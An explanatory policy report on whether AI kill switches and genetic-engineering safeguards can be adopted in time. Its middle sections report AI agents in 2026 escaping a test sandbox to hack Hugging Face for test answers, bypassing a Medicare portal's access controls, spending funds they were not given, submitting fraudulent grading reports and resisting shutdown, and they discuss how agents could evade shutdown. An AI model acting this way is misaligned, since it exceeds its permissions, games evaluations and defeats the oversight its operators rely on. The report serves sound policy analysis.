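# Can AI Fail-Safes and Genetic-Engineering Rules Be Put in Place in Time?

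## What the fail-safes and rules are, and what "quickly enough" means

A fail-safe is a measure that brings a system to a safe state when something goes wrong, like the brakes that clamp when a lift's cable snaps. In artificial intelligence (AI), the word refers mainly to the ability to restrict, suspend or shut down a model. Genetic engineering has no such off switch, so its safeguards are mostly rules about who may make or alter which DNA, and under whose supervision. Governments have adopted some of these measures, companies follow others voluntarily, and many exist only as bills and proposals. Whether they can take effect before the harms they are meant to prevent depends on who resists them and how long the delays are.

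### The safeguards

The AI safeguard that gets the most attention is the kill switch. People use the term both for the mechanism that shuts a system down in an emergency and for the legal power to order its use. These are different, because a government can hold that power over a company that never built the mechanism. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, an explainer on a bill that two members of Congress introduced in July 2026, lists several steps short of a full shutdown: a developer could refuse new requests, cut off particular users, give the model less computing power or disable a single ability.

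Shutting a model down only helps if somebody notices the problem. Testing before release can reveal dangerous abilities. Incident-reporting rules require companies to tell an authority when something has gone wrong, and audits let outsiders check that companies do what they promised. These duties usually apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, which laws tend to define by the computing power or money used to train them. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run a copy that the developer can't switch off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio with guidance from more than 100 experts, says that nobody can recall such a model after release.

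On the biological side, synthesis screening means checking orders for made-to-order DNA or RNA, and the customers who place them, before the supplier ships anything. The supplier is a convenient point of control, but benchtop synthesizers weaken it by letting buyers make DNA in their own laboratories. Limits on heritable genome editing concern changes to eggs, sperm or embryos that pass to later generations. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. Much of it is uncontroversial, but work that makes pathogens more dangerous is disputed. Edward Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes experiments of this kind, in which researchers tried to make highly lethal influenza viruses transmissible among mammals.

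This report treats AI and genetic engineering together because they raise similar problems. Both are dual-use, meaning that the same ability can serve good and bad ends. A model that finds security holes for a system's owner can find them for a thief, and knowledge of how a virus spreads helps both vaccine makers and attackers. Private firms drive much of the work in both fields, but public money still pays for a lot of biological research, which gives governments influence there that they mostly lack in AI. Both technologies also cross borders easily, so a strict rule in one country does little about a laboratory or data centre in the next.

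AI has also begun to speed up biology. General-purpose models can supply details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices build biological weapons. Specialised biological tools have far less protection. Only 3% of 375 such tools had any safeguard, according to a summary of the report by BISI, a research institute. It is uncertain how much the difficulty of getting materials still holds people back. But if AI removes the shortage of know-how, materials are the remaining obstacle, and screening DNA orders becomes more important.

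### Why rules tend to come late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, it is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. By the time the harms show, people have built factories, habits and careers around it, and "control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. In Collingridge's example, it would have been easy in 1908 to change how people designed and used cars, but impossible to foresee the air pollution they would cause.

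The second half of the dilemma, entrenchment, involves more than money already spent. Genus and Stirling identify several mechanisms in Collingridge's work. Competitors race to perfect one design and stop exploring others. Experts with a stake in that design shield it from criticism. Scale also makes a technology harder to reverse, especially one with long lead times, large units, high capital costs and infrastructure that serves nothing else. AI developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of data-centre investment, which fits that description very well. Genetic engineering fits it less well. Parson notes that basic gene-editing kits were already on sale for about $200 when he wrote, so the problem is less the technology's scale than the number of people who have access to it.

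Collingridge thought his dilemma could be managed. He wanted societies to keep several technical options open and to prefer decisions whose mistakes are easy to find and undo. The record since then is also better than a strict reading of the dilemma would suggest. Parson reviewed some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and found that control often catches up. In these cases, advocates of control lose the first dispute or two while, for example, millions of polluting cars reach the road. The rules then tighten as the damage becomes more obvious and the remedies get cheaper.

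This pattern doesn't offer much comfort, for two reasons. First, Parson himself says that catching up works only where nature is forgiving and nothing collapses irreversibly in the meantime. Second, his successes mostly involve familiar hazards, such as known pollutants, and a small number of well-run facilities, such as nuclear plants. He puts AI and synthetic biology among the harder cases because each term covers a loose set of activities, and the danger depends on what people choose to do with a general ability. A rule written for the whole set can easily restrict the wrong activities. Laboratory research is a partial exception, since a public funder can stop paying for an experiment while experts argue about it.

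Lawyers have a related idea, the pacing problem. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, explains in the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021) that a fast-developing technology affects society too quickly for governments to protect people through laws and regulations. Collingridge's dilemma is about knowledge and power, whereas the pacing problem is about speed, and a government can have one problem without the other. It may know exactly what rule it wants and still be late. Legislatures consider few issues in a session and often don't take one up until after a disaster. Agencies must support each new rule with more analysis than they once did, and then defend it in court. When a US appeals court ruled in 2001 on Microsoft's conduct towards its competitors, the conduct was six years old, and the judges remarked on how long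 that is in computing.

Marchant's answer is soft law: guidelines, codes of conduct, private standards and other measures that courts cannot enforce directly. It is quick to adopt, and ignoring it sometimes has consequences. Leading journals, for example, refuse stem-cell papers whose authors have not followed agreed research standards. But he and a colleague examined 634 soft-law programmes for AI and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring compliance. Some of the time saved by adopting soft law quickly is therefore often lost in getting people to follow it.

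### Counting the months

The delay in putting a rule in place has four stages, counted from the first serious warning. Recognition delay runs from that warning until somebody with standing puts forward a concrete proposal. Enactment delay runs from the proposal to legal adoption, and implementation delay from adoption to the day the rule binds and an authority can enforce it. The last stage runs until coverage is adequate, where coverage is the share of the relevant companies, laboratories or countries that the rule reaches. How much coverage is adequate varies a good deal. An incident-reporting scheme is useful when half the industry belongs to it, but a screening scheme may not stop a determined buyer if even one careless supplier is outside it.

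Safeguards are in place quickly enough if the sum of the four delays is shorter than the time from the same first warning until serious harm becomes possible. The test uses the point when harm becomes possible because, from then on, a missing safeguard means relying on luck, even if nothing happens for years.

As an invented example, suppose recognition takes 12 months, enactment 24 and implementation 18, and the rule covers everyone on the day it takes effect, so coverage adds no delay. The total delay is 54 months. If the dangerous capability doubles every six months, it doubles nine times in that period, so when the rule takes effect the capability is 512 times as great as it was when it prompted the warning.

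That does not make the danger 512 times as great. Harm may depend on a threshold, and that threshold sets the deadline. If serious harm becomes possible at 100 times the starting level, capability reaches that level in just under 40 months and the rule is 14 months late. If it takes 1,000 times, the deadline moves to about 60 months and the same rule is in time. A tenfold error in estimating the threshold shifts the deadline by only 20 months, less than the enactment delay alone. So if the doubling is steady, a rough estimate of the threshold can still give a usable deadline.

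The table shows how the invented result moves when one piece of the delay changes.

| Invented case | Months | Doublings | Growth in capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| New law, full coverage at once | 54 | 9 | 512 times |
| New law, plus 12 months to reach enough companies | 66 | 11 | 2,048 times |
| Existing power, no new law needed | 30 | 5 | 32 times |
| Existing power, with 6 months to comply | 18 | 3 | 8 times |

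Real delays can be much longer than the invented ones. From 1981 to 2010, the US workplace safety agency took more than seven years on average to develop and issue a standard, according to *Workplace Safety and Health*, a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The fastest took 15 months and the slowest 19 years. Officials and experts attributed the long waits to procedural requirements, shifting priorities and demanding court review. At the invented pace, seven years allows fourteen doublings, or growth by a factor of more than 16,000. Workplace standards differ from rules for AI or DNA synthesis, and the wide range of times matters as much as the average.

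An existing power helps so much in the example because no legislature has to vote, which removes the largest part of the delay. Assuming zero enactment delay is optimistic, since officials still have to draft an order and survive a challenge to it. An old power may also fit a new technology badly. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), which doubts that AI needs wholly new law, notes that maritime law long defined a ship as a "manned" vessel. An order under a statute like that could fail against a ship with no crew.

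A rule that updates itself helps only after the first 54 months, when the technology keeps advancing and a fixed rule would fall out of date. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that every revision needs a new statute, which takes 24 months to enact and 18 to implement. In those 42 months the capability doubles seven times, a factor of 128. If the original law instead requires an agency to reset the threshold every year, the capability doubles only twice between revisions, a factor of four. In 1990 the US Congress made the mistake of tying a graduated set of clean-air duties to the ozone standard then in force, although the law already required regular reviews of that standard. When the regulator changed the standard seven years later, the duties no longer made sense, and years of litigation followed.

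*The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) names two ways out of Collingridge's dilemma, flexible regulation and earlier prediction of where a technology may lead. Earlier prediction shortens the time it takes to recognize a problem, while flexible regulation makes every later revision of the rules faster. Parson argues that controls adopted under deep uncertainty must be able to loosen as well as tighten, and that technically competent bodies would need more authority to adjust them. He admits that this flexibility has a drawback, since it moves some power from elected legislators to experts. Review dates also invite lobbying. California adopted a zero-emission vehicle mandate in 1990, starting with 1998 models, and reviewed it every two years. The reviews let regulators adjust to what carmakers could manage, but they also led to repeated delays.

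### The danger of being early

There are good reasons for some delay, which the discussion so far has treated as a problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers may entrench ineffective measures if they act early and may leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) criticizes one writer who was already urging governments in 2014 to regulate AI "early and often".

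The most obvious risk is writing the wrong standard into law. In 1958 the US Congress banned any food additive that caused cancer in animals, at a time when scientists thought carcinogens were rare. Later work suggested that around half of all chemicals could cause some cancer in animals at very high doses. Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, but the courts refused, and Congress did not change the law until 1996. In faster-moving fields, a rule could be out of date before it takes effect. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives the example of a regulation narrowly tailored to one form of digital deception, which may be useless or counterproductive by then. It adds that such laws can rule out innovations nobody has made yet.

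A rule can also protect the large companies it was meant to restrain, because compliance has fixed costs that they can easily afford but that would bankrupt a start-up. Exempting small developers reduces this problem. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, raises another objection in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He expects a government standard to become "a sort of false baseline of safety" that companies meet but don't exceed, when they might otherwise have competed to be safer. This assumes that companies do compete on safety, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how the pace of development pushes them to put speed ahead of risk management.

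Forgone benefits are harder to weigh, because nobody can count the treatments or products that a rule prevented. Reason, for example, blames years of approvals and paperwork for the lack of a commercial drone industry in the United States. That loss may well be real, but legislators can repeal a bad rule, whereas no later decision can recall an engineered pathogen in circulation or a dangerous open-weight model on thousands of machines. Still, the food-additive ban stood for 38 years, so anyone who wants early rules has good reason to write an expiry date into them, which forces the legislature to reconsider them.

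## How fast the dangers are arriving

A rule is in time only if it works before serious harm becomes possible, and nobody can measure that date directly. Researchers can measure how quickly AI systems improve, and companies and governments have recorded actions that some systems took without permission in 2026. Jade Leung is chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models. She says in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that she loses sleep over how fast AI moves compared with the governments that must react to it. There is good evidence on how fast the technology is improving, but much less on when it becomes dangerous, particularly in biology.

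### The measured pace of AI

AI researchers compare models on benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with known answers. A benchmark stops being useful once the best models solve nearly all of it, so Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than three dozen of them in its Epoch Capabilities Index. The index has no natural unit, so Epoch set the scale to give Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, a score of 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150.

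Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this ability gained only 6 points a year. Progress was even faster in late 2026. In its November 11 newsletter, Epoch reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous best, and it soon found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. At 14 points a year, the best score would have been about 167 that month, so the record came about half a year early.

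A government can't use any of this to judge how dangerous the models are, because no score on the index marks the point at which a model could help cause a disaster. Progress may also be less general than it looks. In April 2026 Epoch AI found a clear acceleration on several measures, but noted that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test built on a complex board game, in which AI systems struggled to learn from experience.

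The index is more helpful for estimating how long a dangerous ability would stay in a few companies' hands. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, came out in June 2026 and scored 152. The best closed model had passed that level seven months earlier, in November 2025. If that gap holds, a government that first learns of a dangerous ability when a leading company releases it has about seven months before someone publishes an open-weight version, which nobody can recall.

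METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, rates AI agents by the length of the software tasks they can complete. Agents are models that can use tools and act over many steps. For *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR timed skilled people on a set of tasks, then had agents attempt the same ones. METR fits a curve to each agent's results to estimate its time horizon, which is how long a task takes people when the agent has a 50% chance of completing it. GPT-5's time horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

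In January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with every 196 days over the longer record. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* put the doubling time at about 129 days by October and the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at about 12 hours. At that pace, the horizon would double nearly 13 times, instead of nine, in the 54 months that the invented law took. Agents would then be completing tasks that take a person about 40 working years, which is implausible enough that the trend should not be extended that far.

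A 12-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can replace an employee for 12 hours, because METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them. Agents do much worse when people judge the work as a whole. METR is also running out of hard tasks. It considers readings above 16 hours unreliable and lists no horizon for several newer models. Some apparent successes also come from cheating. Metavert notes that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate.

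AISI's tests of hacking skill come closer to measuring an actual danger. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. Three months later it put the figure at 4.7 months, and two models released that spring beat the new trend, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes. Anyone who had planned a law around the first estimate had a little over half as much time as they thought. AISI cautions that its results don't show how models would perform against defended company systems, or when they will reach any particular threshold.

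The pace could change again, because AI now does part of the work of improving AI. Inc. Russia reported that AISI's leaders warned the British prime minister in a letter on November 30, 2026, that this could speed up progress considerably as early as 2027. At Anthropic, models working under human supervision did most of the work on 26% of research tasks in August, up from less than 1% in February. According to a summary by Globaia, METR assessed Anthropic and saw no clear bottleneck over the next 12 months.

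Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and many of the figures in AISI's letter are the companies' own. AISI's leaders also acknowledge that shortages of computing power or training data could slow AI progress. According to their letter, companies use their strongest models internally for months before release, so a government that watches only public releases will recognize a danger late.

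### What AI agents did in 2026

On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had left an isolated test environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills and had deliberately made them less likely to refuse such tasks. The models were looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it.

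Experts disagree about how much to conclude from this. In an interview for Stokel-Walker's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (2026), Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, objects to the word "rogue". In his view, the agent did the job it was given by cheating. Matt Suiche, an engineer at a security company, says in Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026) that his firm's agents already get similar results without the latest models. If he is right, holding back the newest models would not remove the danger.

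OpenAI had also switched off the protections that its customers' models run with, so the incident is weak evidence about ordinary use. But OpenAI had called the test environment "highly isolated", and the isolation failed. It is also unclear who noticed first. OpenAI says its own security team spotted the activity, but Martin (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* that the company learned of the hack from Hugging Face weeks later.

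On June 18, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got past the access controls of a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI spotted the breach in August and told the government on September 10, in an email to a public mailbox. The government's own systems had missed the breach, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) lists that failure among the subjects of the official investigation.

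The damage was small. The agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". It is more worrying that the people responsible for the portal didn't learn of the breach for 84 days, about two-thirds of the time METR's horizon takes to double.

OpenAI began publishing a list of rogue AI incidents in September and had listed 19 by mid-October. Most date from May or June, and the company often found them months later, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). One agent downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that had blocked its request. On June 26, another model spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. OpenAI discovered the spending in September. In the most recent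 incident, on October 6, a model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports.

Other companies have had similar trouble. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* counts two disclosed cases at Anthropic and one each at Meta and Google, and says that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity. These numbers can't show whether misbehaviour is becoming more common, because nobody knows how many cases went unnoticed or how hard each company looked. OpenAI warned against using its first six reports to judge how often incidents happen, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI also decides which incidents to publish, and Reuters reported that its officials knew agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki in the spring but chose not to disclose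 it.

The incidents prompted bills in the US Congress, and OpenAI says it has since cut models off from the live internet during training and testing and extended its monitoring. But monitoring may get harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in the AISI study *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

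### Viruses designed by AI, and beginners in the laboratory

The evidence in biology mostly concerns single steps towards a weapon. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organization in California, used AI models trained on DNA to design complete viral genomes. Sixteen of the designs produced working viruses. All of them infect bacteria, and viruses of this kind may one day help treat antibiotic-resistant infections. The researchers released the study as a preprint in September 2025, and the journal *Science* published it in August 2026.

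The study did not show that AI can design a virus that is dangerous to people. The researchers started from a small virus that biologists have studied for decades, and the models' developers had left viruses that infect humans out of the training data. An experienced laboratory had to build and test the designs, most of which failed. Still, a model that can write a whole working genome can produce sequences unlike those of any known virus, and software that screens DNA orders by looking for known sequences could miss them.

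Somebody also has to do the laboratory work, and the evidence on how much AI helps beginners is mixed. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of tests. When it was released, the UK government announced that AI was helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they previously couldn't do. That doesn't show that a beginner could make a weapon, which takes materials and a long series of steps that all have to work.

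*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomized trial by the research group Active Site, found no clear benefit from using AI. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted virology-related tasks, half with AI models and the internet and half with the internet alone. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the other group completed the core sequence, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but that could also be chance.

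The trial could not rule out a moderate benefit from AI, because only nine people finished the sequence. The models it tested are also out of date. The best score on Epoch's index rose by about 26 points between June 2025 and November 2026, more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The results therefore don't show how a beginner would do with a current model.

### How much time that leaves

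Researchers who expect catastrophic capabilities within a few years rely heavily on the idea that AI will speed up its own development. In *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and far surpasses people by the end of that year. Progress would then outpace the measured trends, because each generation of models would arrive sooner than the last. But research may not accelerate this way while experiments still need scarce computing power and models still misread ambiguous results. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* reports that fully autonomous self-improvement had not happened by November 2026, but that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were already worried that their strongest internal models might be too capable to release safely.

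Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think the main limits on how fast AI changes society lie outside the laboratory. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes inventing AI methods from developing useful products and from adopting those products across the economy. Adoption is slow because organizations have to change how they work, and slowest where mistakes can kill people. Factories, for example, needed decades to gain much from electricity because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around electric motors. If AI follows the same path, societies have decades to adapt, and Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make them more resilient than impose drastic limits on the technology.

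Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption works well for harms that come from widespread use, such as bad automated decisions in hospitals or banks. It works less well for misuse and laboratory accidents, which can happen before industries reorganize around AI. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so slow adoption offered no protection. But the way the incident ended supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because Hugging Face's defenders stopped the intruder, and they analysed the attack with GLM-5.2, a freely available model well behind the most advanced ones.

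Practical limits may leave more time to act in biology. Laboratory skill takes practice, experiments fail for reasons that no manual covers, and some materials are hard to get. If these obstacles hold, the deadline for safeguards depends less on the next AI model than on how long skills and materials stay scarce, and materials will stay scarce only as long as suppliers check their buyers.

These views imply very different deadlines. If serious harm becomes possible in three years, the hypothetical law that takes 54 months would come a year and a half too late, and only using an existing power, which takes 18 or 30 months, would be fast enough. If it takes twenty years, even a regulator that needs seven years to set a standard can finish in time, and legislators would do better to wait for evidence than to base a law on today's guesses.

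Darren Jones, a former British minister, thinks governments can act before the dispute is settled. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* quotes a letter in which he wrote that the debate runs from the end of humanity to "marketing hype", but "either way, governments must now step in". His conclusion is too quick, because whether starting now makes a difference depends on when the dangers arrive. If a law takes 54 months to put in place, starting now instead of three years from now decides whether it is in time only if the deadline is between 54 and 90 months away. A law started now would still miss an earlier deadline, and one started in three years would still meet a later one.

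A high chance of catastrophe within three years is therefore a poor argument for a slow law, though a late law can still prevent some harm if the worst takes a while to happen. A low chance is an equally poor argument for waiting, because the deadline may still fall within those three years. The cost of being wrong also matters, and it differs greatly between measures. A halt to training would be very expensive if Narayanan and Kapoor are right. A duty to report incidents would cost little, and under one Australia could have learned of the Medicare breach some weeks earlier, though not before OpenAI noticed it in August.

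## How an advanced AI system could be shut down

Refineries and chemical plants have safety systems that halt a process when instruments detect dangerous conditions. Several US politicians want an equivalent for advanced AI, and some also want officials to be able to order a shutdown. An AI system is harder to halt than a refinery because it rarely runs in one place. A model may run in several data centres at once, and the agents that use it may run on someone else's computers.

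*The Law of Stop* (2026), by the law professor Oren Perez, separates the model from the program around it. The model only produces output. When a user asks an agent to send an email, the model writes a request, and an ordinary program with access to the email account carries it out. The operator can stop that program by revoking a password, closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model writes next. In experiments, models have sometimes interfered with attempts to shut down themselves or other agents, so Perez wants the controls to be where the agent can't alter them.

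### Where someone can intervene

A kill switch can work at many levels, from the electricity supply to the software that lets an agent act. *AI Kill Switches*, an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues, 2026), describes an "intervention owner" for each level, the organization that can carry out a shutdown there. This may not be the company that developed the model. At every level, the owner can act narrowly or broadly. The table combines the explainer's examples with Perez's list of the places where someone can halt an agent. The levels overlap in practice because one company may own several.

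| Level | Who controls it | Narrow action | Broad action | What it disrupts or misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and power | Chip owner, data-centre operator, electricity utility | Disconnect one chip | Cut power to a whole site | Stops other customers' work and may destroy the logs |
| Data centre | Cloud company or developer | Stop one server | Close the whole centre | Stops every service there, but an agent can restart elsewhere |
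| Network | Internet and cloud providers | Block one address | Cut connections between many addresses | Interrupts ordinary traffic while the software keeps running |
| Model service | Developer or the cloud company hosting the model | Disable one ability | Stop the model answering anyone | Breaks products built on the model; earlier instructions may still go ahead |
| User access | Developer or the business selling access | Suspend one account | Cut off all customers | Shuts out lawful users; a banned user can try another model |
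| Agent software | Business running the agent | Revoke one password or cancel one session | Halt all of a company's agents | Leaves tasks half done; the agent may find another tool |

The right shutdown measure depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the developer can close the account and hardly anyone else will notice. If an agent has escaped from a test without its developer's knowledge, several companies may have to act together. Feldgoise and colleagues note that whoever issues the order must first identify the source of the incident, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, and how to reach the people who control that measure. Someone must also check that the measure worked.

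Australian officials took 84 days to learn of the Medicare breach, and even a perfect shutdown switch would have been useless to them until then. Once it is clear which system to shut down, a hosted model can be taken offline quickly. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two models from every customer after the US government gave it a 90-minute deadline.

Some limited shutdown switches are already on sale. MuleSoft, a subsidiary of the software company Salesforce, sells a product that can halt a single request, one agent or a customer's entire account. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), it works by blocking the credentials an agent needs, and MuleSoft says the block holds even if the agent tries to evade it. Perez has this kind of control in mind, but it only works on agents that a business has connected to it.

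Controls built into chips are at the other extreme. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that stop working unless their licence is regularly renewed. Unlike most switches, these wouldn't need someone to intervene to stop a system, so they could work even on machines an official can't reach. But whoever issued the licences would have power over every customer's computers, and the Center for Data Innovation's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024) opposed such plans. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) also lists controls for data centres, including limits on the connections between chips and checks on what the chips are being used for.

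A shutdown at any level doesn't undo the agent's earlier actions. It can't recall an email or a payment the agent has sent, and somebody has to find and repair any records the agent changed.

### Copies that a developer can't reach

A developer can switch off a hosted model because customers reach it through servers that the developer controls or rents. The commentator adakonig writes in *The Wrong Lever* that such a model "has an owner to call". Downloaded copies of an open-weight model don't depend on those servers, so they keep running even if the developer closes its service.

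Authorities could still act against some of those copies at the lower levels in the table. A large deployment needs many chips, and a cloud company can cut off a customer that rents them. Shutting down thousands of small copies, or a data centre in a country that refuses to help, is much less practical. Switching off a leading closed model may also help for only about seven months, which is how long open-weight models have recently taken to catch up.

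Agents can also keep working after a shutdown attempt, even if no one has published a model. An agent's program may run on a rented server while it sends requests to a model that another company hosts. If the developer cuts off the model, the program remains and may be able to use another. If the cloud company stops the server, someone can restart the program elsewhere. Hugging Face's defenders halted the OpenAI agents from Hugging Face's side, without knowing whose agents they were.

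Computer security faced this problem earlier with the Conficker worm, which began spreading in November 2008. Containing it took antivirus companies, internet service providers and the registries that manage web addresses. Their effort was voluntary, and Perez quotes a participant who recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". Similarly, none of the AI laws Perez examined requires the companies behind a single agent to cooperate in stopping it.

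### What has stopped harmful AI so far

Perez also investigated whether technology or legal authority is usually what is missing. He took 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms, and had one AI model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI classify each case independently. He settled their disagreements by a fixed procedure and judged the hardest cases himself. After he removed the cases in which AI played only an incidental part, 1,213 remained.

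In 972 of these, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. That share is high partly because the database collects failures, so it is unlikely to include a shutdown that quietly prevented harm, and partly because Perez did not count a product that its maker withdrew after the harm was complete. Among the 241 cases where something stopped the system, private organizations made the decision in 76, government agencies in 58 and courts in 41. Platforms or cloud providers cut the system off in 34, and a built-in technical cutoff, the closest thing to a kill switch, stopped it in only 32.

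In 340 of the 972 cases, someone could have stopped the system but didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but Perez judged that legal authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126, which suggests that the law is the main problem.

For autonomous systems, however, he found the reverse. Technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases, and legal authority in only five. This is weak evidence about the agents that worry governments now, because just six of the 30 were software agents and most of the rest were vehicles and robots. The classifications are also uncertain. The two models' answers on whether a stop had been feasible matched only about 60% of the time, and much of the result for the whole set depends on Perez's decision to treat deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap.

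Still, the study is a good reason for a shutdown law to require companies to build the means of shutting a system down, as well as giving someone the authority to order it. Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies and found binding stop requirements in seven. Only three of those, from the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam, provide for stopping a system while it runs. The EU requires a "stop" button or something similar on high-risk systems, but gives no public authority the power to press it.

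### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would create both the duty and the authority. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. The bill would cover an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices, and if the company offers such technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. It would exempt purely personal, academic or non-commercial use.

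These tests leave out most start-ups, but they could also miss a dangerous model from a company with little revenue. Because computing gets cheaper, a fixed sum buys a more capable system every year, so the bill requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to update the definitions annually.

Within 90 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to issue a rule requiring covered companies to maintain four abilities:

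- to stop the model from producing output;
- to end users' access to it;
- to suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use;
- to shut the whole system down.

The Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder steps, such as slowing a model down or moving the services that depend on it to an earlier version. Companies would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it.

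A covered incident can take four forms. An AI system may sabotage a lawful instruction to shut it down. It may hide an ability or action from the mechanism that monitors it. It may kill at least ten people or cause at least $100 million in economic damage through an action its developer or operator did not intend. Or there may be a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by removing its own safety restrictions.

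Once the Secretary determines that one of these has occurred, he or she may order action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Sabotage or concealment is enough, without any deaths. But the Secretary can't use this emergency power before an incident occurs, even if tests show that a model is about to become dangerous.

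The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating data, warn users as far as practicable and confirm that it had carried out the order. The government would then verify this through an audit, remote data or an inspection. Penalties could reach $2 million a day for breaking the bill's ordinary rules and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. For a company that barely meets the revenue test, the penalties for 25 days of defiance could equal a year's revenue from the technology. A much larger company might decide it could afford to pay them and delay complying.

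The bill's most serious gap concerns testing. It defines a covered incident as one that happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. This sensibly spares testers from reporting every bad behaviour they provoke on purpose. But the Hugging Face intrusion began in one of OpenAI's internal tests. A government lawyer could argue that the test ended when the models reached the internet because, under the bill, red-teaming takes place "in a controlled environment". OpenAI's lawyers could reply that it was still "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. Congress could remove the doubt by adding that any effect outside the test environment counts.

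If passed, the bill could take effect sooner than most safety rules. Nothing in the text delays the emergency power, so the Secretary could in principle use it from the first day, although a company might not yet have built the means to comply. The 90-day deadline for the rule is ambitious, since the US workplace safety agency's fastest standard took 15 months.

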